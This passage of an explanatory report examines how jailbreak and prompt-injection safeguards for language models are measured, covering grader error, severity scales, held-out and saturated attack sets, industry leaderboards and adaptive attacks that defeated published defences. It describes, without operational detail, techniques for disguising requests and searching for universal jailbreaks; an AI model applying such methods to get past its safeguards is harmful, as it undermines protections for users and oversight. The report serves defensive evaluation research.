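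Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, which rules out comparing the best of 392 tries with a single try. They must also measure those quantities validly.

An attack's measured success rate can be misleading if the "harmful" requests used to test it aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were acceptable. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in that category for two OpenAI models. A grader can correctly report that a model answered a harmless request, but that answer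 isn't evidence that the model is unsafe.

The grader's own errors can also create a difference between systems that are equally safe. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time on both system A and system B, and the grader is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured success rates are nevertheless 46% for A and 60% for B. For 1,000 attacks on each system, their figures work out as follows:

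| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 500 | 500 |
| True successes the grader finds | 380 | 450 |
| Failures the grader calls successes | 80 | 150 |
| Measured successes | 460 | 600 |
| Grader errors | 200 | 200 |

The grader makes 200 errors on each system, but on A it mostly misses successful attacks, while on B it mostly counts failed attacks as successes. A developer that replaced B with A could therefore report a 14-point safety improvement that doesn't exist, and the grader's identical accuracy on the two systems would seem to support the claim.

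The same problem can arise when testers compare one model with and without safeguards. If *a* is the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes the grader finds and *f* the share of failures it wrongly calls successes, then on average

measured rate = *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*).

Suppose safeguards cut the true attack success rate from 40% to 4%, and the grader detects 90% of successes but counts 5% of failures as successes. The measured rate falls from 39% to 8.4%, so a 90% reduction appears to be 78%. More than half of the successes recorded with safeguards are misjudged failures, because 96% of attacks now fail.

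Missed successes distort a relative reduction less than false alarms do. A grader that raised no false alarms but found only 69% of successes would record success rates of 27.6% and 2.8% in this example, which is still a 90% reduction. However, both rates and the drop in percentage points would be too small.

If testers know *t* and *f*, they can solve the equation for the true rate. They need to estimate both separately with and without safeguards, because safeguards can change the kind of response the grader receives. An output classifier may let through only half an answer, and a grader may grade fragments less accurately than complete text. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a grader's accuracy separately for each system and attack method, which studies rarely do. They cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose two graders often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours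 as a harmful answer but seldom made that error with other models.

### The quality of the help

A jailbreak can get a model to cooperate and still produce a poor answer. Disguising a request to hide it from a classifier also makes the task harder for the model, which may have to piece together a scattered question and encode its answer.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much jailbreaks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They tested two jailbreaks that split up the request and disguised the output. The model answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without a jailbreak, 32.3% with the first and 49% with the second. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first jailbreak therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second about half.

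The experiment used harmless questions, so it shows only indirectly how much answer quality an attacker would lose on a weapons question. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that the large gap between the two jailbreaks suggests attackers could develop others that damage the model's abilities less.

Safeguards can make the answers attackers get less accurate without lowering the attack success rate. If a classifier blocks a simple disguise for a harmful request, attackers may switch to an elaborate one that still gets an answer every time, but with more mistakes. Someone who receives ten precise steps, three of them wrong, may be no closer to a working result than someone who was refused. A rubric that rewards detail can fail to capture this loss of accuracy, and a grader without expert knowledge may score the wrong steps as highly as correct ones.

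### Severity scales

An attack success rate gives every success the same weight. If 40 of 100 attacks succeed without safeguards, and only the four most dangerous of those succeed with them, the success rate falls by 90% even though the worst attacks work as well as before.

Some testers therefore grade how serious each success is. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the method used at Scale AI, a company that sells this kind of testing. Graders first rate the request on its own, because a harmless answer can make a malicious request look innocent. They then rate how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. The two ratings determine the severity. For example, a response that provides a working scanner, which looks for weaknesses in a system, is a medium-severity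 finding if the user asked to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target.

In July 2026, soon after it restored access to Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks themselves. It rates each cybersecurity jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output that matches the work of experts or greatly speeds them up.
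- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work to find scores zero.

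The sum of the scores places the jailbreak on a scale from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated 0, no matter how widely it has spread. Assessors can raise the final level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposed a new critical flaw in widely used software, for instance, or if the developer had no quick way to fix it.

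Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic would rate a jailbreak as severe if it had gotten a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could. A jailbreak with the same result today would rate 0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

A jailbreak's level can change while the safeguards stay the same. It may fall when a comparable tool becomes available, or rise when someone posts the technique online. Developers can use the level to decide how urgently to respond, but a change in level is not evidence that the safeguards have become stronger or weaker.

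Other organisations are working on similar scales. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, proposed its own CVSS-style system. According to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026), it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. 0DIN scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10, partly by how many companies' models they affect. A technique that enables many kinds of cyberattack but works on only one company's model could score high for breadth on Anthropic's scale and low on 0DIN's.

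All of these scales depend on judgement, so two assessors could agree on every fact about a jailbreak and still place it at different levels. To score capability gain, they must decide which existing tools to compare the model with and how much an expert would benefit. Adding up the scores for each axis also treats different strengths as interchangeable, so a weak technique that anyone can find may score the same as a powerful one that few people can find.

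Developers also have a stake in the result, since a severe rating puts pressure on them to act. FAR.AI, a non-profit led by Adam Gleave, tests models for several leading developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave and his co-authors report that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

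Testers can measure a reduction by reporting the number of successes at each severity level, with and without safeguards. Averaging the levels would be a poor measure, because Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A level 4 jailbreak and a level 0 one are together far worse than two at level 2, although both pairs average 2.

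## Tests on fixed and held-out sets of attacks

The easiest way to test a safeguard is to compile a list of attacks once and run it with and without the safeguard. These attacks are **static**, meaning that testers fix them in advance, without regard to the defence under test. Other testers can repeat the experiment or run exactly the same attacks against a second defence. Whether the result holds for other attacks depends on how the testers compiled the list and whether the defence was trained on similar attacks.

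### Anthropic's fall from 86% to 4.4%

In the best-known result of this kind, Anthropic reported in early 2025 that its classifiers had cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. For this test, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) guarded the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an input classifier and an output classifier, both built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had its refusal training both with and without the classifiers, so the difference measures only the classifiers' effect.

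The attacks all sought answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. The team disguised these questions by combining published jailbreaks, techniques that Anthropic's own testers had found against prototypes, and text transformations such as ciphers, translation and rewording. It then discarded every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a "helpful-only" model, a version of Claude trained to assist with anything. Without this filter, a prompt too garbled for any model to answer would have counted in the defence's favour.

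The filter also raises the baseline. The 86% is the success rate of attacks that already work on a model with no inclination to refuse, and a typical attempt by a real person succeeds far less often. Sharma and colleagues ran a second comparison on a random tenth of the queries that people had sent during Anthropic's bug bounty, with these results:

| Safeguards in place | Approximate attack success rate |
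|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | 16% |
| Refusal training | 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input classifier and output classifier | 0.5% |

On the bug-bounty queries, the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate by 13.5 percentage points, compared with 81.6 on the synthetic prompts. The relative reductions are almost the same, at 96% and 95% respectively. This is encouraging but partly accidental, because the two tests used different classifiers and different thresholds for success. In the synthetic test, an answer had to cover only a quarter of the topics in an unprotected model's answer, including at least two harmful ones. Answers to the bug-bounty queries had to reach half the unprotected model's score.

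Anthropic's announcement reports 10,000 synthetic prompts. The paper gives the same two rates for "held-out" attempts and reports 5,681 attempts that used building blocks absent from the classifiers' training. With either number, the 95% confidence interval around 4.4% would extend about half a percentage point each way. More prompts would narrow the interval, but they would still be disguised versions of the same ten questions.

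The classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%. The 0.38-point rise in refusals was measured on 5,000 ordinary conversations. The classifiers blocked chemistry conversations more often. Among 1,000 from WildChat, the model alone refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. They also flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but 1.5% of those in MMLU, an easier exam-style test.

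An output classifier can also recognise a harmful answer too late. Sharma and colleagues checked this on 10,000 complete outputs. The system flagged 96.7% of them, but in 117 cases the text a user would have seen before the cut-off was already harmful. That is a little over 1% of attempts, which is not negligible when the safeguards have reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

The result is now historical, since Anthropic has replaced both the model and the classifiers. The attacks that Cunningham and colleagues later tested on GPQA got past this design. A participant in Anthropic's public demonstration found a universal jailbreak within a week of the announcement. The 4.4% figure covers only the attacks on the list, and people who attacked the system afterwards could look for others.

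### What "held out" can mean

A **held-out set** consists of test attacks that developers don't use to train, tune or select a defence. Without one, a classifier could score well by memorising its training examples.

One held-out set can be a much harder test of a defence than another. If a tester writes 1,000 variations on a single trick, and the developer puts a random 800 in the training set and 200 in the test set, the 200 test prompts are new to the classifier, but it has trained on 800 near-copies of them. The table ranks five ways of holding out attacks, from the easiest test to the hardest.

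| What is new in the test | What the defence may already have met | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The same requests and the same methods of attack | A random tenth of one collection |
| Requests | The same methods of attack | Known jailbreaks applied to a different weapon |
| Attack families | The same requests, disguised in other ways | Ciphers, after training on role-play |
| Attackers | Public methods that many people use | Attempts by people whose work the developer never trained on |
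| Dates | Everything known when the developer finished the defence | Attacks devised after release |

Sets from new attackers rank higher than sets of withheld attack families because a developer can withhold only the families it knows about, while new attackers may bring others. This order is only a guide. People who read the same forums often try the same tricks, so a set from new attackers may be easier than one built around an unfamiliar method. Later attacks bring in new people, who may also have read about the defence. A set can be new in several ways at once, and a good description of a test states each of them.

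Sharma and colleagues tested classifiers on held-out attack families, using 5,681 attempts with building blocks and transformations missing from the training data. Some attempts were entirely new jailbreaks or attacks designed to evade classifiers. The team also trained classifiers of five sizes and found that accuracy fell less between familiar and unfamiliar attacks when the input classifier was larger.

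Surprisingly, the output classifiers performed better on the held-out set than on familiar attacks. Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations. First, they had chosen the held-out attacks for their unfamiliar inputs, and an unfamiliar question can still produce a familiar kind of answer. Second, the unusual ways of disguising requests tended to make the model answer badly, and strange-looking answers were easier to flag. A set of attacks can therefore be held out for one layer of safeguards but not for another.

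### Choosing a defence by its test score

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tested on about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They held out attackers by including only red-teamers whose exchanges they had never used to train a classifier. This kept one person's successive refinements of an idea from appearing in both the training data and the test.

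On these exchanges, a probe that read activations from every layer of the model's network had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, close to the rate for a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the probe and the classifier did better than using either alone. The combined score was

combined score = *α* × probe score + (1 − *α*) × classifier score,

where *α* is the weight on the probe. The team chose the value of *α* that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test set itself.

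If a developer tests several versions of a defence and picks the one with the lowest measured attack success rate, that rate is likely to be below the version's true rate by chance. Suppose ten versions all let through 20% of attacks, and each is tested on its own random sample of 100 attacks. The standard error of each measured rate is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points, and the lowest of ten such measurements is on average about 1.5 standard errors below the true rate. The developer would report a rate of about 14%. With 7,000 attacks in each sample, the standard error falls to about 0.5 points, and the developer would report about 19.3%.

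The bias in Cunningham and colleagues' result is probably smaller still. They tuned only one number, *α*, and tested every value on the same exchanges. Values close together produce nearly the same decisions, so one of them is less likely to score well by chance than one of ten unrelated defences. The best evidence is that equal weights (*α* = 0.5), which require no tuning, worked almost as well as the best value. Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 used weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

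The check on equal weights doesn't cover every choice the team made. The team also used the exchanges to compare methods of training the probe and different numbers of network layers, and luck may have affected which option won each comparison. A developer can remove this bias by making all such choices on one set of attacks and measuring the final system once on another. Cunningham and colleagues did run a new test on their finished system, by having people attack it.

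The researchers counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point, even if harmful text had already appeared, and they acknowledge that this may understate the attack success rate. They also limited exchanges to 20,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), so the results don't extend to attacks that depend on much longer prompts.

Tuning can also affect the 2025 result. Sharma and colleagues set the blocking thresholds of their two classifiers to catch as many attacks in their jailbreak dataset as possible while keeping false refusals within fixed limits. They set only two thresholds and had thousands of attacks, so tuning could hardly account for a difference of 81.6 points.

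### Benchmarks that have become too easy

A fixed list of attacks also becomes less useful over time. Developers train new models to refuse the prompts on it, or similar ones, until even models without added safeguards block nearly all of the attacks. The benchmark is then **saturated**, which leaves little room to measure the benefit of additional safeguards.

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first tried AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests. They set both aside because the success rates without any added defence were 0.7% and 2.2%, already too low to show much of a reduction.

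If the baseline jailbreak success rate is 0.7%, a new safeguard can lower it by at most 0.7 percentage points, and a test of ordinary size can't detect so small a change. On 300 prompts, 0.7% is two successes. If the safeguard stopped both, the measured rate would be zero, but its 95% confidence interval would still extend to 1.3%, above the baseline.

The team then tested their defence on 300 behaviours from HarmBench, a harder collection. The defence wrapped each request in protective instructions and had the model review its own answer before release. It cut the attack success rate from 34.0% to 9.7% on Qwen and from 21.7% to 4.0% on Llama, although attackers succeeded much more often when they could try again. On AdvBench, the same safeguards would have appeared to have almost no effect.

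Old attack sets remain in use after they stop being informative. Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, an entry in a database of AI tests, describes a set of 995 prompts taken from human red-teaming conversations and marks it as saturated after results from 81 models. Readers would learn little about a developer's latest safeguards from near-perfect safety results on those prompts.

Tests of false refusals can saturate too. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* reports this for the popular XSTest set of 450 prompts, which pairs harmless requests that sound dangerous with unsafe ones. Bayoumi and colleagues still found it useful for testing their layered defence, which raised false refusals on the 250 harmless prompts from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. When most models already do well on a benchmark, their scores can't improve much but can still get much worse, so the benchmark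 can still show whether a safeguard increases false refusals.

When testers replace a saturated list with harder prompts, the way they select those prompts can make a useless safeguard look effective. Suppose 100 attacks each work half the time. Testers run each attack once on an undefended model, keep the 50 or so that succeed, and run those against a safeguard that does nothing. About half fail this time, so the safeguard appears to have cut the success rate by 50%. Testers can catch the mistake by running the selected attacks again without the safeguard, because the undefended rate will also be about 50%. Sharma and colleagues avoided the problem by filtering their prompts on the helpful-only model and then measuring both rates on a different model.

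### FAR.AI's price for a universal jailbreak

Independent organisations now run standard sets of attacks against models from several developers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that the non-profit FAR.AI ran in July 2026. FAR.AI collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published research, code repositories and online communities. It rewrote many of them because developers tend to patch the exact prompts that circulate widely.

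The building blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. FAR.AI tested 1,000 chosen at random and 500 chosen to favour techniques its experts expected to work. The team tried each attack with requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. It called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

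| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The cost is the average amount an attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit would spend before finding a universal jailbreak. If a share *u* of random attacks is universal and each attack costs *c* to try, the average cost is *c*/*u*. For Grok 4.5, *u* is 63 in 1,000 and the average cost is $58, so *c* is roughly $3.70. This estimate is rough because Timm and colleagues also correct for attacks that largely duplicate one another.

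The team had no successes to average for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it calculated a statistical lower limit. If a share *u* of all possible random attacks were universal, the chance of finding none in 1,000 independent tries would be (1 − *u*)^1000. That chance drops below 5% when *u* exceeds about 0.3%, so finding none makes a higher share unlikely. At an invented price of $10 an attack, an attacker would then have to spend at least $3,300 on average to find a universal one.

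A lower limit of this kind depends on the tester's effort as well as the model's strength. If 10,000 attempts had failed instead of 1,000, the limit would be ten times higher for the same model. The gap between $58 and $14,000 therefore compares an estimated cost with a lower limit set by how much FAR.AI tested. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the organisation's announcement, notes that the true cost for the two stronger models could be higher, and that the figures measure the difficulty of a search, not a market price.

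The limit also applies only to random search through static attacks. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that repeatedly query a model and adjust to its replies, which may find a jailbreak for less. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave described the test as deliberately not the hardest possible. Expertise made a great difference even among static attacks. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones.

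Attacks can succeed on many requests even when a test finds no universal jailbreak. An attack that got answers to 70% of the requests in each domain would miss the 75% threshold in every domain and not be counted. The threshold makes sense if the concern is a novice who needs help with many steps, but for someone who needs only one answer, the relevant measure is the success rate on that request.

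The announcement overstates one finding when it describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that obtained harmful information in every domain tested. Under the technical report's definition, a universal jailbreak has to work in at least one of the five domains, and most of those that random search found worked in only one. Experts found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, although they had found ten on its predecessor, Grok 4.3.

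### Private prompts and combined scores

FAR.AI published its taxonomy of attacks, which developers can now train against. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company updated in December 2026, keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Two of its benchmarks cover attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons, using single prompts and longer conversations. Gray Swan has run both on 54 models and reports the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards. These are its results for three models from November 2026:

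| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker making ten of them would have a 13% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical-weapons safeguards at least once, and a 44% chance for Gemini 4 Neon's. FAR.AI's count of zero for GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with Gray Swan's 2.3% for the newer GPT-6.2 Sol, because FAR.AI counted techniques that work on most requests, while Gray Swan counted single successes.

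Keeping test prompts private makes it harder for a developer to train on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the prompts are realistic or harmful. The privacy is imperfect, because testing a closed model involves sending the prompts to its developer's servers. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises private red-teaming and safety training to the companies that build models, so Gray Swan also has a commercial interest.

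Gray Swan gets its attacks from public competitions in which people try to break anonymised models. An attack developed against one model will probably work better on that model than on others. A model that appeared in a competition could therefore score worse on the resulting benchmark than an equally robust model that didn't.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the company's Safety Index on 1 December, with results for 56 models. The index draws on five evaluations. One is a version of *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark of requests that bear on national security and public safety, and another tests whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. Its score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers, with more weight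 on the first, so false refusals also lower the score.

A single score makes models easy to rank but hides how often each one refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. For example, if refusals count twice as much as answers, a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones scores 86.7, and so does one that refuses 85% and answers 90%. The second model gives harmful help three times as often. Anyone interested in jailbreaks needs the separate rates, and preferably the adversarial test result on its own.

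For the index, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever safeguards those include, but runs open models on its own computers without safety classifiers. This reflects what a determined attacker would face, because anyone who downloads an open model can leave the classifiers out. With this setup, a closed model may rank above an open one because of its classifiers, its refusal training or both.

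### The resilience gap

MLCommons, the benchmarking consortium, measures a difference instead of a single rate, and has the same automated evaluator judge responses with and without jailbreaks. MLCommons defines the **resilience gap** as

share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses under attack.

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that the average gap in version 0.5 was 19.81 percentage points across 39 text models and 25.27 points across five models that also accept images. Thirty-five of the 39 text models received a lower safety grade under attack. The jailbreaks were publicly known, so these results reflect what an attacker could do without inventing new ones.

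The gap was smaller in the latest version, 1.0. Maple and colleagues reported that eight open models gave unsafe responses 11.08% of the time without jailbreaks and 18.65% with them, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. This does not show that models had become more than twice as resilient, because version 1.0 covered a different group of models and MLCommons had planned to change both the evaluator and the range of attacks.

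An unsafe model can also have a small gap. A model that gives unsafe responses to 60% of plain requests and 65% of disguised ones has a gap of 5 points. Another with rates of 1% and 10% has a gap of 9 points but is far safer under attack. A developer could also narrow the gap by making its model worse at refusing plain requests. The gap is therefore meaningful only alongside both rates.

### Rankings and reductions

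Most of these tests compare finished products, or the same product under different requests. Only two run the same attacks with and without a safeguard to measure how much it reduces jailbreak success.

| Test | What it compares | Same model with and without safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without classifiers | Yes |
| Bayoumi and colleagues | Two small open models with and without added defences | Yes |
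| Cunningham and colleagues | Classifiers and combinations of them on stored exchanges | No |
| Timm and colleagues | Four developers' products | No |
| Gray Swan | Models from many developers | No |
| Artificial Analysis | Closed products and open models without classifiers | No |
| MLCommons | The same system with and without jailbreaks | No |

A ranking can show customers and regulators which product best resists a given set of attacks, but not why. Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 differ in their underlying models, refusal training and classifiers, and any of these could account for part of the difference that FAR.AI found. The ranking therefore doesn't show whether removing Fable 5's classifiers would expose hundreds of universal jailbreaks or none.

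Outside testers generally cannot compare a closed model with and without its safeguards, because only the developer can switch them off. FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should publish test results from before and after adding safeguards. It found that Anthropic had reported on the capabilities of "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without matching results for the protected models, while Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the protected model. Researchers can test open models both ways themselves, as Bayoumi and colleagues did, but those models come without the classifiers and account monitoring used in the leading commercial products.

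## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence

An **adaptive attack**, unlike a static one, is an attack that someone develops or tunes against the particular defence under test, ideally with full knowledge of how that defence works.

The difference between random testing and an adaptive attack matters most when failures are rare. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker who understands the system chooses inputs deliberately and may find a failure quickly.

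### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers learned to test this way on image classifiers. An **adversarial example** is a picture altered so slightly that people barely notice, but enough to make a classifier put it in the wrong category. The standard attack calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make an error more likely, then adjusts the picture slightly and repeats this many times.

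*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven disrupted the gradients that standard attacks rely on, for example by adding randomness, so those attacks failed even though adversarial examples still existed. Attacks designed around each disruption fully defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other, within the limits that each defence's designers had set for attackers. One of the two remaining defences, which trained the classifier on adversarial examples, still classified 47% of images correctly under attack.

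In their 2019 guide, Carlini and his co-authors say testers should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers do when they publish an algorithm and keep only the key secret. A defence may depend on a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. The guide calls resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the defence "an absolute bare-minimum".

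Designers can accept the need for adaptive testing and still do it poorly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past 13 defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and Tramèr and his co-authors concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each one needs careful tuning to its target.

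### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

When researchers turned to language models, many went back to fixed lists of attacks or used general-purpose attack programs without adapting them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied the older standard of adapting attacks to each defence to 12 published defences. They tested two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, on jailbreak requests and the other ten on **prompt injection**, in which someone hides instructions in material an AI system reads, such as an email, to turn the system against its user.

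The team used four kinds of attacker:

| Attacker | Knowledge and access | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based program | Full access to the model's internals | Large; the published method makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning | The defence's published description, the system's outputs and a score for each attempt | 32 sessions of five attempts for each test item |
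| Search program guided by a language model | The system's outputs and, for filters, the filter's confidence score | Up to 800 queries per scenario |
| People in an online contest | The system's actions and whether the attack worked, but not whether a defence was in place | More than 500 participants, with $20,000 in prizes |

AI agents can now develop adaptive attacks themselves. The reinforcement-learning and search attackers did this by proposing an attack, observing the result and trying again. But people still did some of the tuning that Tramèr and his co-authors had thought essential, such as writing a separate scoring rule for each defence the reinforcement-learning attacker faced.

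The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds protective text to the prompt, and the gradient-based program succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model to resist known attacks. Success rates against most of the other ten defences also exceeded 90%, whereas the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. For instance, one defence against prompt injection had let through 2% of a static set of attacks, but the search program succeeded against it 96% of the time.

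These rates don't show how much each defence reduced attack success, because that requires a comparison with an undefended system. Nasr and colleagues report this comparison for the search program. The table gives their results for five setups of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading Google model at the time. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the system completed when not under attack.

| Added defence | Static attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
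|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard prevented all of the static attack's successes, but only 11% and 29% of the search's successes, respectively. PIGuard was the most effective of the five defences, but it also prevented the system from completing almost half of the ordinary tasks it could otherwise do.

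Some defences did better on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini than on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Spotlighting, which marks trusted text so that the model pays more attention to it, lowered the search's success rate from 75% with no added defence to 47% on GPT-5 Mini, but only from 100% to 99% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team expects that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, but did not test this.

Contest participants eventually defeated every challenge, although most of their submissions failed. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. On a smaller Gemini model, 28.8% succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. These rates are a poor measure of a defence because participants differed in skill and effort.

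Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the 12 defences, since the benchmarks differed and the team chose the attack it thought most likely to work against each one. The team also left out systems that fix their plan of action before reading untrusted material, because its attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. The results therefore don't show that every kind of defence fails. They also don't give a success rate against a commercial stack, because the team tested each defence separately.

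### Whether an expensive attack refutes a defence

The team gave its attackers ample computing power because it wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that would be. Breaking good cryptography would take more computation than anyone has, and the team doesn't think a defence offers that kind of security if a cluster of processors can break it within 24 hours.

Many safeguards, however, have a more modest purpose. Clymer and colleagues' safety case treats them as a way to delay attackers, which can reduce harm even if every jailbreak eventually succeeds. The 2019 guide, which Carlini also co-wrote, offers some support for this view. It requires attackers to stay within the conditions under which a defence is claimed to work, and says that an attack outside them may be valuable research but "is not a break of the defense". If the same rule applied to the time an attack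 takes, an attack that took a day would refute a claim that jailbreaks take at least a week of expert work, but one that took a month would not.

A claim about the resources an attack requires can be tested only if the developer quantifies them. The figure should also cover later attackers, who need almost none once someone has published a universal jailbreak. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports both computation and success rates. Its adaptive attack succeeded up to 53.4% of the time against a defence with a reported attack success rate of 0%. The best attack on the paper's own replacement defence reached 7% and took 13 times the computation.

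The defences in the table seem to have done little even to increase the effort needed to attack Gemini 2.5 Pro. The median number of queries before the first success rose from 13 to at most 46, a small increase for an automated attacker. These medians somewhat understate the added effort because they exclude scenarios in which the search never succeeded.

### Success as a function of the query budget

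A success rate per attempt does not determine what a persistent attacker will obtain. In each row of this invented example, 1% of single attempts succeed:

| Chance of success on each independent attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every behaviour | 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 10% for a tenth of behaviours, zero for the rest | 1% | 7% | 10% | 10% |
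| 100% for one behaviour in a hundred, zero for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

An attacker who makes 100 attempts at each behaviour succeeds on 63% of the behaviours in the first case and 1% in the last. A tester who makes one attempt per behaviour can't tell these systems apart.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated jailbreak attempts on several models with 159 harmful requests. For any one request, the chance that every attempt failed shrank by the same factor with each new attempt. Averaged over all the requests, this chance usually shrank much more slowly, because a few requests were extremely unlikely to succeed on any one attempt. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, had no such requests, so attackers succeeded on all 159 within the budget of attempts.

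Testers can use this pattern to predict success at budgets they can't afford to test. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, made *n* attempts per behaviour and estimated how the chance of success varied between behaviours. They then predicted the result of a larger number of attempts, *N*, with the formula

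share unbroken after *N* = share unbroken after *n* × (*n*/*N*)^*α*,

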